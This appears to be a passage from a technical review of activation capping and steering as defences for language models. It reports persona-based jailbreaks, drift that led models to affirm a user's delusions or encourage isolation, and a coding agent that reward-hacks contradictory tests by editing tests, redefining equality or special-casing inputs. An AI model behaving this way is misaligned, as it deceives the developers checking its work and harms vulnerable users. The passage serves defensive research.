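Calibration takes far more computation than the clamp. Besides the 912,000 responses, each setting in the sweep required answers to 1,100 jailbreak prompts and 3,112 benchmark problems. Four percentiles and three widths make about 50,000 answers for each position of the block, if the researchers ran every combination in full. The operator has to repeat at least part of this work for each new model, because the directions and thresholds are specific to its activations.

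Training the floor into an adapter removes the need for a clamp during generation. The adapter in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* took at most 200 training steps of eight examples each. However, changing the threshold requires retraining the adapter, whereas with a clamp the operator can change one number.

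## What capping the Assistant Axis did to harmful answers and benchmarks

With the floor set at the 25th percentile, two chat models gave about half as many harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a character, and their scores on four benchmarks hardly changed. Before testing the floor, Lu and colleagues studied whether models move along the Assistant Axis during a conversation and whether harmful answers become more common when they do.

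### Persona drift in simulated conversations

Persona drift is movement away from the default assistant character during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had one language model, the auditor, play a user talking to the model under study. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems that people might bring to therapy, and the nature of AI. For each domain, the researchers wrote five user personas, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism, and had a model generate 20 topics for each persona. This gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They ran the experiment with three different auditors (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) in case one auditor's habits affected the results.

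All three target models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis in coding conversations. They moved much further from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever auditor played the user. Projections in writing conversations were mostly stable, but Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a similar tendency in characters set by a system prompt, with LLaMA-2-70B drifting significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

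The auditors' instructions may have exaggerated the drift. The auditors were told to play humans "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior", and some of the personas seemed likely to encourage drift. For example, one simulated user in the philosophy conversations was a media artist who treats conversations with models as collaborative world-building. The experiment is good evidence that models can drift without a jailbreak, but it can't establish how often this happens with ordinary users.

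A model's position on the axis also seems to depend mainly on what the user has just written. The content of the latest message strongly predicted where the next response fell, but it explained only 10% of the variance in how far that response had moved from the previous one. Projections were low after messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to reflect on its own workings or asked what its experience was like, and high after technical questions, requests for edits and other bounded tasks. A steady decline over 15 turns may therefore occur mostly because the user's messages become more personal or more insistent.

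### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

To test whether drift matters for safety, Lu and colleagues ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model received one of 275 role prompts and an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question, such as how to run a ransomware attack. Ten first questions per role gave 2,750 openings, and the researchers followed each with 440 harmful questions.

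The further the first response lay from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the second question harmfully. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation between openings. Much of the rest presumably depends on which character the model is playing. *Coherence, Not Conformity*, a blog post about the study, estimates from the chart that the harmful response rate was about 5% for the angel and 35% for the demon, although both are about equally far from the assistant. Responses near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, so a floor on the axis can be useful even though the correlation is moderate.

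The correlation does not show that the activation's position on the axis causes the harmful answers, because a role prompt both moves the activation and includes a reason to comply. Steering tests this more directly. When Lu and colleagues added the axis vector at a middle layer, harmful answers to jailbreaks fell significantly, and steering in the opposite direction raised them slightly.

The steered models usually still engaged with the question. For example, Llama was told to be an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment. It proposed vandalism and cyber attacks when unsteered, but boycotts and reporting violations to regulators when steered towards the assistant.

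*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for the idea that such jailbreaks work by changing the model's character. In a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona, successful persona-based jailbreaks produced much higher projections onto an "evil" direction than direct harmful requests that failed. But part of the difference could come from the harmful content of the answers, since the comparison is between successful attacks and failed ones.

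### Harmful answers with and without the floor

For the main test, Lu and colleagues used their 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. Without a jailbreak, the three models answered the harmful questions harmfully only 0.5–4.5% of the time. With a jailbreak, the rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%, depending on the model. The researchers then applied the floor to Qwen and Llama, but not to Gemma. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, a news summary of the study, gives the rates for each model:

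| Model | Harmful answers, no floor | Harmful answers, with floor | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's article about their paper gives a figure of roughly 50%. Neither source explains the difference. The higher figure may come from the search over settings, where picking the best result inflates it, and the lower one from a later run. The rates in the table are consistent with Anthropic's figure, so about half is the safer estimate.

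The rate of harmful answers fell by 42 percentage points in Qwen and 32 in Llama, far too much to be chance with 1,100 prompts. But the floor removes only 50–54% of the harmful answers that the jailbreaks add, so both models are still much less safe than they are without a jailbreak. An attacker can also try more than once. If each of five different jailbreaks had an independent 41% chance of working on Qwen, the chance that at least one would work would be 93%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but a determined attacker would probably succeed.

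Grading errors are unlikely to explain the effect either. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with a human on 91.6% of labels. If it mislabelled 8.4% of harmful answers and 8.4% of harmless ones at random, the true reduction would be about 56% in both models, which is larger than the measured one. Errors that depend on an answer's style are a greater concern. Capped models often redirect a request instead of refusing it, so a judge that tends to label polite but partly harmful answers as harmless would make capping look more effective than it is, and the overall agreement rate can't reveal that bias.

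### Benchmark scores

The four benchmarks were IFEval for following instructions (541 problems), MMLU Pro for general knowledge (1,400), GSM8k for mathematics (1,000) and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence (171). Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected the floor might weaken a model's "soft skills".

According to *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, the capped models did about as well as the originals on all four benchmarks, and sometimes better. Qwen's score on GSM8k rose from 81% to 83%, and Llama's on EQ-Bench rose from 83.1% to 84.1%. These gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 1,000 problems, the 95% margin of error on a score of 81% is about 2.4 percentage points. On IFEval, the margin for a model that scores 80% would be about 3.4 points, so the results can rule out a large loss of ability but not a loss of a point or two.

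The choice of benchmarks also favours the floor. Most of the problems are short, bounded tasks, and requests like these kept models near the assistant end in the simulated conversations. The floor should therefore correct less on them than in a long emotional conversation or a piece of fiction. This makes good benchmark scores weak evidence about quality in the conversations where the floor corrects most.

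### Capping along the first principal component

A floor along the first principal component of the role vectors stopped fewer jailbreaks than one along the Assistant Axis, and it also appeared to lower benchmark scores more, especially in Qwen. The benchmark comparison is unreliable because Lu and colleagues ran this experiment with vLLM, which is faster than their usual software but, they found, gave scores 2–3% lower. They expect the losses would shrink if they switched back. The benchmarks therefore give little support to their preference for the Assistant Axis.

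This experiment also helps show which end Lu and colleagues counted percentiles from. In Qwen, the 1st percentile worked better than the 25th for the first component. They describe the 1st percentile as the stricter setting, which makes sense only if they counted down from the assistant end. If they counted the same way for the Assistant Axis, their main setting corresponds to the 75th percentile in a standard library.

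### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also tested the floor on individual conversations that had gone wrong. They kept the user's messages word for word and had the model write new replies with the floor in place.

In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience and mentioned that their family was worried. Without the floor, Qwen hedged at first but ended up affirming the theories and encouraging the user to discount a relative's concern. With the floor, it discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. It also did not flatly deny that an AI could have experiences. The researchers would have considered a flat denial a poor answer too.

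Two other conversations involved users in emotional distress. In the first, Qwen presented itself as the user's only companion, supported their plans to withdraw from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the second, Llama claimed a special relationship with a user who was growing attached to it, and later endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With the floor applied, both models offered support but also suggested contact with other people, and Llama treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. Lu and colleagues do not claim that these replies are the best way to respond to someone at risk.

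In the remaining example, a jailbreak prompt assigned Qwen the role of a broker of insider information. Without the floor, the model complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the projection moved back into the assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs. With the floor, the model still accepted the role, but it refused unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

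Replaying the same user messages to both versions of the model gives a controlled comparison, but the auditor or researcher playing the user wrote those messages in response to the original replies. A user who received a more careful answer early on might have calmed down, in which case the replay makes the capped model's task harder than it would have been. Or they might have rephrased the request until they got the answer they wanted, in which case the replay makes the floor look too effective. Some messages may also refer to things the capped model never wrote, although Lu and colleagues report that this did not seriously disrupt the conversations.

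A stronger test would let the user respond to the capped model and cover enough conversations to measure how often each version causes harm. The replays are a handful of examples that also served as a check on the chosen setting, so they are not fully independent evidence for it. Anthropic's public demo, built with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, lets anyone test the method informally by chatting with capped and uncapped versions of Llama side by side.

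### Other models and longer sessions

Lu and colleagues list several limits on their findings. They used only dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Many larger models use a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some parts of the network. None of the models tested wrote out its reasoning before answering, and none was among the most capable available. The users in the drift experiment were simulated, and the researchers recommend repeating it with people.

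Lu and colleagues' finding that coding conversations are stable may not carry over to other settings. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models as coding agents in long sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, including both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Part of the study followed sessions for up to 1,500 steps, while Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations lasted at most 15 turns. The drift was mainly in the models' tone and how they presented themselves, so it may not correspond to movement along the Assistant Axis.

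*ContextEcho* also tested a remedy that needs no access to activations, which was to insert an exchange of about 78 tokens once, before the next request. This largely restored the intended assistant manner. A company would have reason to prefer this remedy if it worked as well as a floor on activations, but nobody appears to have compared the two on the same conversations.

The other main limit is the assumption that a single direction represents the assistant character. Lu and colleagues think this assumption is probably flawed, since a model may represent part of the character nonlinearly or only in its weights. Work on empathy suggests how much a few directions can miss. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found several directions that changed how empathetic a model's replies were. Persona prompts also changed the empathy scores substantially, but only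 about 3% of the squared size of the resulting activation shift lay in the space spanned by those directions. The share could be much higher for the Assistant Axis, which was found by comparing personas. Still, a floor on one direction probably leaves much of a persona in place, which would fit with the capped Qwen continuing to play the broker.

### Rebuilding the axis in 31 languages

No independent replication of the Assistant Axis capping test appears to have been published yet. Meek and colleagues applied the same operation to a different behaviour. The closest to a replication is *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), which rebuilt the axis in Qwen 3 32B and steered with it but did not test capping.

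They used only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, translated into 30 other languages. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, so the direction doesn't depend on having hundreds of roles. They also combined a jailbreak that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot with 315 harmful requests in each of nine non-English languages. Steering towards the assistant cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%. This supports the claim that the axis influences harmful behaviour, although they tested only one jailbreak and steered by addition rather than capping.

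The axes for other languages differed from the English one, with cosines from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling noise can explain only a small part of this. The axes from two separate runs had a cosine of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, so if both languages shared one underlying direction, their axes should have a cosine of about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886). Translation errors could explain some of the gap, since no native speakers checked the translations. Yoo and colleagues found that steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help more often than steering along the English axis, by an average of 2.1 percentage points.

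The threshold transfers across languages less well than the direction does. Yoo and colleagues projected the model's average default activation in each language onto the English axis at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues capped. The average was above the English threshold in English but below it in all 30 other languages, so a floor calibrated in English would alter the model's default behaviour in all of them. The effect would tend to be strongest in languages with the least text on the web, and so the least training data, because their averages tended to be lowest.

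The effect of those edits is unknown. They might improve safety, because earlier research found that models comply with harmful requests more often in languages with little training data. They might also make ordinary answers worse, which the English benchmarks would not detect. An operator serving users in several languages should at least calibrate a separate threshold for each language, and may need separate directions too.

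### Warmth and role-play

People often worry that capping will make models colder and less useful for fiction. The geometry of the axis gives this some support, since poets, bards and dramatic personalities lie towards the end that the floor keeps the model away from. Requests for a specific authorial voice were also among the messages that lowered the projection, so a novelist's request could trigger larger corrections than a programmer's. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing. *Coherence, Not Conformity* adds that full role-play isn't harmful in itself if both sides understand that it is a performance.

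The objection about warmth is the weaker of the two. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the assistant end, the models completed the phrase "I would describe myself as" with traits such as friendly, kind and helpful more often, so that end of the axis is evidently not cold, at least in these models. Llama's small gain on EQ-Bench also suggests that capping did not damage its understanding of emotions, though the benchmark tests how well models rate the feelings of characters in a dialogue, not how warm their own replies are. Warmth also has more than one component. Ha and colleagues found that steering one component of empathy shifted others as well, so a capped model could become more supportive in one respect and less so in another.

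Some loss of warmth might also be acceptable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to give warmer replies, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability, which is also when the models studied by Lu and colleagues tended to drift. But Ibrahim and colleagues changed warmth through training, so their results do not show that a floor on activations would make a model more accurate.

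The concern about fiction is harder to answer. In the same base-model experiment, steering towards the assistant made Llama describe itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. Because the floor is added code, an operator could lower it or switch it off in a storytelling product. But its users would then have less protection against persona-based jailbreaks, which often look like requests for fiction. Lu and colleagues suggest having LLM judges compare pairs of steered and unsteered replies. Doing this with stories and role-play would directly measure what writers lose.

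## Capping a reward-hacking direction in a coding agent

Meek and colleagues applied activation capping to a coding agent, Qwen3.5-27B, that reasons at length before each action and sometimes cheats on its tests. They capped its activations at layer 35 of 64 on every reasoning token it generated, but not on the prompt. At the stricter thresholds, the caps cut hacking from 27% of runs to 3% or less, but steering by addition did at least as well. Capping one layer was enough, whereas Lu and colleagues needed blocks of 8 or 16 layers for the Assistant Axis.

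### Tests that only a hack can pass

The programming tasks come from Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, who had a language model corrupt the tests of existing problems. In the version that Meek and colleagues used, the tests contradict each other, for example by requiring f(2) to equal both 4 and 5. Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of hack:

- editing the tests
- redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds
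- counting calls in order to return a different answer the second time
- recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs

They had no reference solutions against which to check the corrupted tests for these problems, so a few tasks may be faulty.

The agent may submit up to ten times and learns when a submission fails the tests. On a related set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

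Meek and colleagues started from 103 transcripts, one per task, of which 42 ended in a successful hack. A transcript averaged about 80,000 tokens and took about three hours on a data-centre graphics processor, which limited how much they could test. They ran each method twice on each of 30 tasks, for 60 runs. The model had hacked ten of these tasks in the starting transcripts and not the other 20, so the 27% baseline applies to this mix of tasks, not to coding work in general. They also ran each method 60 times on the original versions of the same problems, which had correct tests, to measure its effect on ability.

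### Spikes in the projection before a hack

Before steering with u, the difference-in-means direction from declining towards hacking, Meek and colleagues found that the projection onto it was especially volatile shortly before the model wrote about a hack or carried one out. The maximum projection over a stretch of reasoning was consistently better than the average at predicting whether the next action would be a hack, after accounting for the turn number, the amount of earlier reasoning and the number of earlier submissions.

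Suppose one window of 20 tokens has 19 projections of 1 and one of 15, and another has 20 projections of 2. The second window looks slightly more suspicious by average projection (2 versus 1.7), but the first looks more suspicious by maximum (15 versus 2). A cap at 4 would change only the token at 15, whereas adding −4 to every projection would change all 40 tokens and still leave the peak at 11. A cap therefore seems like the natural remedy if hacks begin with brief spikes.

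But a spike could accompany the decision to hack without causing it, and the capping results suggest that spikes don't fully explain the hacking. A cap at 0 kept every reasoning token's projection at or below 0 at the output of layer 35, but the model still hacked in 6 of 60 runs.

### Choosing the thresholds

To set the thresholds, Meek and colleagues plotted the projections onto u of reasoning tokens where the model hacks, tokens where it declines to hack, and all other reasoning tokens. The distributions overlap, so no threshold separates them cleanly, and the researchers tried caps at 0, −4, −8, −12 and −16. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, because the projection measures position along u, not the amount of hacking.

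They reserved eight of the hacked transcripts for choosing thresholds and other settings, but they report test-task results for the whole range of thresholds. This shows how the effect changes as the threshold gets stricter. However, anyone who picks the best row is using the test results to choose the threshold.

Meek and colleagues expect a cap to alter only a "small, predictable fraction" of a transcript, but they give no figure for the share of tokens changed.

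### Caps, floors, addition and written rules

The table shows some of the settings, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. The "rules direction" is built from sentences in which the model cited written principles against hacking. A run counts as an honest submission if the final submission is a genuine attempt at the task and the model doesn't hack afterwards.

| Method | Hacked | Honest submission | Original problems solved |
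|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 27% (18–37) | 60% (49–70) | 75% (65–83) |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% (0–7) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap on u at 0 | 10% (5–18) | 67% (56–76) | 75% (65–83) |
| Cap on u at −8 | 3% (1–10) | 72% (61–80) | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap on u at −16 | 0% (0–4) | 85% (76–91) | 73% (63–82) |
| Adding −6 along u | 0% (0–4) | 78% (68–86) | 77% (67–84) |
| Cap on an optimised vector at −8 | 2% (0–7) | 75% (65–83) | 63% (53–73) |
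| Adding an optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% (0–4) | 92% (84–96) | 82% (72–88) |
| Floor on the rules direction at 16.5 | 10% (5–18) | 58% (48–68) | 73% (63–82) |
| Adding 8 along the rules direction | 3% (1–10) | 80% (70–87) | 72% (61–80) |

Adding an optimised vector to every reasoning token at strength 16 worked better than capping in this experiment. With the vector added, the model never hacked, submitted honestly in 92% of runs and solved 82% of the original problems, and no cap matched all three results.

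Every cap at −4 or below clearly reduced hacking, since its interval was entirely below the unmodified model's. But there were too few runs to rank these caps against the other methods that reduced hacking to between 0% and 3%. A rate of 3% is two hacks in 60 runs, and if two equally good methods produced two hacks between them, both would come from the same method about half the time.

The rise from 75% to 82% in solved problems amounts to only four more runs. Meek and colleagues tested 21 interventions, and if none of them changed the true rate of 75%, the best of the 21 would still be expected to reach around 85% by chance, treating all runs as independent. The model also solved 82% with the mildest floor, which barely reduced hacking. The result is good evidence that the vector did not greatly harm the model's programming ability, but not that it improved it.

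Optimised addition's advantage in honest submissions is better supported. Its 92% rate is clearly above the unmodified model's 60% and the 72% for a cap on u at −8, though its interval overlaps with that of the cap at −16. Part of this advantage probably comes from the training target, because the sentences the vector was trained to promote include explicit commitments to submit honestly.

These intervals treat the 60 runs as independent, but each task appears twice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns that pooling repeated answers to the same question breaks the assumption of independence. In the worst case, both runs of a task would always have the same outcome, and the effective sample would be 30 runs. The interval would then be 16–41% for the unmodified model and 1–14% for the cap at −8. These still don't overlap, so the main finding holds. Miller also recommends comparing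 methods question by question when they are tested on the same questions, which usually gives more precise estimates. Every method here ran on the same 30 tasks, so this comparison might reveal differences between some methods that the intervals can't distinguish.

### Where the hacks went

A run that doesn't end in a hack need not end in an honest submission. The model may run out of messages, or its last submission may be a hack that fails. The rates in the table correspond to these counts:

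| Method | Hacked | Honest submission | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16 | 36 | 8 |
| Cap on u at −8 | 2 | 43 | 15 |
| Cap on u at −16 | 0 | 51 | 9 |
| Adding an optimised vector, strength 16 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Floor on the rules direction at 16.5 | 6 | 35 | 19 |

The cap at −8 removed 14 hacks but added only 7 honest submissions. The strictest cap did much better on this measure. Some of its gain could come from the fact that steering along u also pushes the model towards finishing the task.

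The floor did not increase honest submissions. A developer would probably still prefer an unfinished task to a disguised hack, because the failure is visible. But the method left nearly a third of runs without a proper ending, and it did not teach the agent to report that the tests are impossible.

### What the smaller edit bought

Meek and colleagues argue for caps partly because they disturb the model less. To measure the disturbance, they compared each edit with the ordinary variation in the model's activations. For a unit direction v, they computed

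κ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, a table of how much each pair of numbers varies together. An edit that moves a token a distance c along v then has size |c| × κ. In other words, the edit is measured in standard deviations of the part of the activation along v that the rest of the activation does not predict. If that standard deviation is 2, κ is 0.5 and a move of 4 has size 2. The mean push of a method is the average size over all tokens, with unchanged tokens counted as zero. Meek and colleagues measured it on five transcripts per setting.

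A cap and an addition along the same direction have the same κ, so the comparison depends only on the average distance each moves the activations. If a cap moves the activations at 10% of tokens by 6 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average is 0.6, compared with 2 for an addition of −2. Meek and colleagues report that capping perturbs activations less than addition does.

This advantage depends on the threshold. The cap at −16 moves any token that starts at 0 or above by at least 16 units, which is twice the size of the strongest addition along u. Adding −2 along u cut hacking to 3%, the same rate as the cap at −8, so that cap is gentler than the addition only if it moves the average token by less than 2 units.

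The smaller edits did not measurably improve the model's ability. Across all the settings tested, the model solved 75% of the original problems with caps on u and 72% with additions along u. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take more than 3,000 independent runs per method, and the longer runs take about three hours each.

With the optimised vectors, the order reversed, and the model solved 66% with caps and 77% with additions. These totals combine three strengths for each method on the same 30 problems, so the gap is only suggestive. It may have arisen because the capped vector was not trained to leave harmless tokens alone. Capping and adding also used different, separately trained vectors, so the gap cannot be attributed to the operation alone.

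A cap still sets a known limit on the projection, which addition cannot do. For example, adding −6 to a projection of 20 leaves it at 14, while a cap at −8 lowers it to −8. This limit could matter for inputs that push the model much further towards hacking than these tasks did, but this experiment included no such inputs.

### Why the floors were weaker

With floors of 5, 10 and 16.5 on the rules direction, the hacking rate was 22%, 20% and 10%, while additions of 8 and 16 both reduced it to 3%. The intervals for the two lower floors lie above those for the additions, but the highest floor's interval overlaps with them.

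Meek and colleagues used a floor because the model does not discuss the principles unless the prompt contains them, and they wanted to supply what was missing. A floor raises the projection only as far as the threshold. If a token just before a hack already has a projection of 17, a floor at 16.5 leaves it unchanged, while adding 8 raises it to 25. Hacking was still falling at the highest floor, so a higher one might have matched addition. The experiment shows that these floors were weak, but it is little evidence about floors in general, especially since Lu and colleagues obtained their results on the Assistant Axis with one.

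### Rules in the prompt

The method that took the least effort was to write the nine principles into the system prompt. They included not special-casing test inputs and reporting impossible tests. The prompt also told the model to check its approach against them before writing code and again after every failed test. Hacking fell to 2% with no visible loss of ability. Given the intervals, this result can't be distinguished from those of the better caps.

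Prompt wording also had a large effect in the original study. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on the same kind of task from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain when it found a flawed test. With the same wording, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated on 33% of tasks, so a prompt that works on one model may be much less effective on another.

Meek and colleagues expect written rules to lose influence over long contexts, for instance when software summarises earlier messages to save space. But the rules kept their influence in the team's runs, some of which could last 120 turns. The team found that a contrary instruction from the user could undo most of the rules' benefit, but did not test the caps against such an instruction.

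### Moving to natural-language tasks

To see whether the directions work outside programming, Meek and colleagues used 400 prompts from the School of Reward Hacks dataset. Each prompt asks for an answer and names a flawed measure for grading it. If the measure counts keywords, for example, the model can score well by repeating them. The researchers used 91 of the prompts to choose new thresholds and strengths, and tested on the other 309. An LLM judge decided whether each answer exploited the measure and whether it was degenerate, meaning empty, cut off or stuck in a loop.

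They also retrained the optimised vectors for these tasks, which have no submission step. The table gives the new thresholds and strengths in brackets after each method, and 90% intervals after the hacking rates.

| Method | Hacked | Neither hacked nor degenerate | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 42% (38–47) | 54% | 4% |
| Cap, original optimised vector (−3) | 34% (29–38) | 63% | 3% |
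| Cap, retrained vector (−15) | 23% (19–27) | 74% | 3% |
| Cap, retrained vector (−25) | 18% (15–22) | 74% | 8% |
| Addition, original optimised vector (20) | 23% (19–27) | 67% | 11% |
| Addition, retrained vector (24) | 12% (10–16) | 82% | 6% |
| Addition, retrained vector (28) | 6% (4–8) | 83% | 11% |
| Addition along u (−24) | 28% (24–32) | 72% | 1% |
| Addition, rules direction (24) | 27% (23–31) | 71% | 3% |
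| Floor, rules direction (40) | 30% (26–35) | 63% | 7% |

Every method reduced hacking, so directions from coding transcripts evidently capture something that isn't specific to code. The larger sample also gives a clearer ranking than the coding test did. With retrained addition at strength 28, the model hacked less than with either retrained cap, and the intervals don't overlap, but 11% of its answers were degenerate. At strength 24, degenerate answers didn't clearly increase over the unmodified model. The hacking rate was still lower than with either cap, though its interval overlaps slightly with the stricter cap's.

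The evidence that a cap itself transfers is weaker. Without retraining, the optimised cap lowered hacking only from 42% to 34%, and Meek and colleagues report no results for a cap on u with these prompts. The simplest version of the method, a threshold on a difference in means, therefore has results only in coding.

A practical weakness of bounding is that the thresholds had to be reset for the new domain. Projections there followed a different distribution, and the useful settings changed substantially. Adding between −2 and −8 along u had nearly eliminated hacking in code, but adding −24 left it at 28% in the new domain. The floor on the rules direction rose from at most 16.5 to 40. A cap set on code would still limit projections on other text, but the limit could be too loose to prevent hacking or so strict that it alters most of the harmless tokens.

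A developer has to collect examples from each kind of work the agent will do. Ninety-one prompts is a modest number, but labelling them requires knowing what reward hacking looks like in the new domain. An agent that moves between code, emails and reports in one session is harder to cap, because it might need a different threshold for each.

### One model and one main testbed

Meek and colleagues tested a single model and one main coding environment, which they attribute to the compute required. They built u from only 24 transcripts, five of which contained no sentences labelled as hacking. They also intervened on only one direction, though a more complex set of directions might describe the behaviour better. An LLM judge labelled the sentences used to build the directions and decided which submissions were honest, so its errors could have made the directions less accurate and shifted the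 honest-submission rates. The hacking rate on code is less vulnerable to these errors because passing a contradictory test is itself the evidence of a hack.

The small loss of ability may not carry over to other models. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a University of California San Diego thesis, also tried to suppress cheating on the 103 ImpossibleBench tasks, by subtracting a direction from a coding model's activations. Subtracting it throughout the text cut cheating from 7.8% to 1.0%, but also cut legitimate solutions from 23.3% to 13.5%. The unsteered model was much weaker than the one Meek and colleagues used. It cheated on only about eight tasks, so the fall in cheating is less certain than the loss of ability.

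The thesis also differs from Meek and colleagues on where to intervene. In its experiments, steering worked only when it covered several layers at once. Steering only while the model processed the prompt cut cheating to 3.8%, and eliminated it on the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat. *Steering Away From Shortcuts* interprets this as a sign that the commitment to cheat forms mainly before the model starts to write. Meek and colleagues got their results from the reasoning alone, at one layer. The best place for a cap may therefore depend on whether the commitment to a hack forms while the model reads the task or only after its honest attempts fail.

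## What clamping costs in response quality

Clamping can make a model repeat itself, lose fluency, bring an unrelated topic into its answers or refuse harmless requests. Most of the evidence comes from fixed-value clamps on sparse autoencoder features, which hold a feature at an unusually high activation on every token. Caps and floors at ordinary thresholds make much smaller edits, so they probably harm responses less, but they can harm them in the same ways.

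### How a clamp damages text

In most language models, each layer rescales the activation to a standard size before using it, so a large addition along one direction shrinks the rest of the activation. Suppose an activation has length 15 and no component along the unit vector v. Adding 7.5v raises its length to √(15² + 7.5²), or about 16.8, so after rescaling the original content has 89% of its former size. Adding 48v raises the length to about 50 and leaves the original content at 30%. The later layers learned from ordinary activations and may not produce sensible output from one like this.

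A clamp can also create unusual combinations of active features. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push a feature beyond its observed range to get an interesting effect. They suspect this is because related features normally become active together, while a clamp changes only one of them. Clamping along v also shifts any other trait whose direction overlaps with v.

The damage can also build up over a long text, since the model continues from its own output. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random fraction of tokens along a direction built from autoencoder features. When they did this to reduce toxicity in Gemma 2 2B, the text became less fluent and more repetitive as they steered more of the tokens.

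In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. Making Gemma write fearful text took more frequent steering. The average probability of fear, according to a classifier, rose by 0.11 with about half the tokens steered and by 0.25 with 87% steered. These results support intervening less often, although a bound intervenes on tokens according to their projections rather than at random.

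### Measuring the damage

Each symptom has its own measures, and each measure has gaps.

| Symptom | Common measure | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Share of three- or four-token sequences that repeat | Counts legitimate repetition, as in lists |
| Loss of fluency | Perplexity under another model, or a judge's rating | Fluent nonsense can score well |
| Forced topic | A judge's ratings for mentioning the topic and following the instruction | The judge may miss indirect references |
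| Needless refusal | Refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Overstates the rate in ordinary use |

The text "the bridge is the bridge is the bridge is" contains seven three-word sequences, three of them distinct. The other four repeat earlier ones, so its repetition score is 57%.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a separate language model. If that model gives the k-th of n tokens the probability P(yₖ), the perplexity is

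exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₖ))

A perplexity of 30 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 30 per token. Lower is usually better, but a model stuck in a loop produces very predictable text, so severely repetitive text can have low perplexity. Perplexity can also rise because the steering worked, since a sudden mention of a bridge is surprising even in a well-written sentence. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore measured repetition as well as perplexity, which they computed with GPT-2.

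### Golden Gate Claude and other clamped features

To clamp a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remaining error. They changed the feature's activity in the reconstruction, left the error alone and added the two parts back together. If the feature has activity f and decoder direction d, clamping it to c amounts to

h ← h + (c − f)d

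A sparse feature is zero on most tokens, and on those tokens the clamp adds cd. The clamp therefore differs from steering by addition only on tokens where the feature was already active.

When Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum observed activity, Claude 3 Sonnet identified itself as the bridge. Golden Gate Claude, a public version that was online for 24 hours, recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Such answers can be perfectly fluent, so a perplexity or repetition score would detect little of what went wrong.

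Clamping can also make a model give fluent but wrong answers. Templeton and colleagues held a feature for addition at five times its maximum activation while the model read a function that multiplies two numbers. Given 1 and 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns their sum. With a feature for code errors held at three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for correct code. The researchers usually stayed between −10 and 10 times the maximum. More extreme values, such as 100 times, typically produced nonsense, including endless repetition of one token.

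### Clamping a refusal feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much clamping a feature to a fixed value for safety degrades a model's responses. They asked Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and collected 52 features that were active during its refusal. They then clamped each feature to 12 and picked the one that most increased refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. The 12 is a raw activation value, not a multiple of the feature's maximum.

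The safety tests included Wild Guard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, some of which are disguised attacks. XSTest adds harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. In Crescendo, another model tries to lead the conversation towards a harmful answer over up to ten turns.

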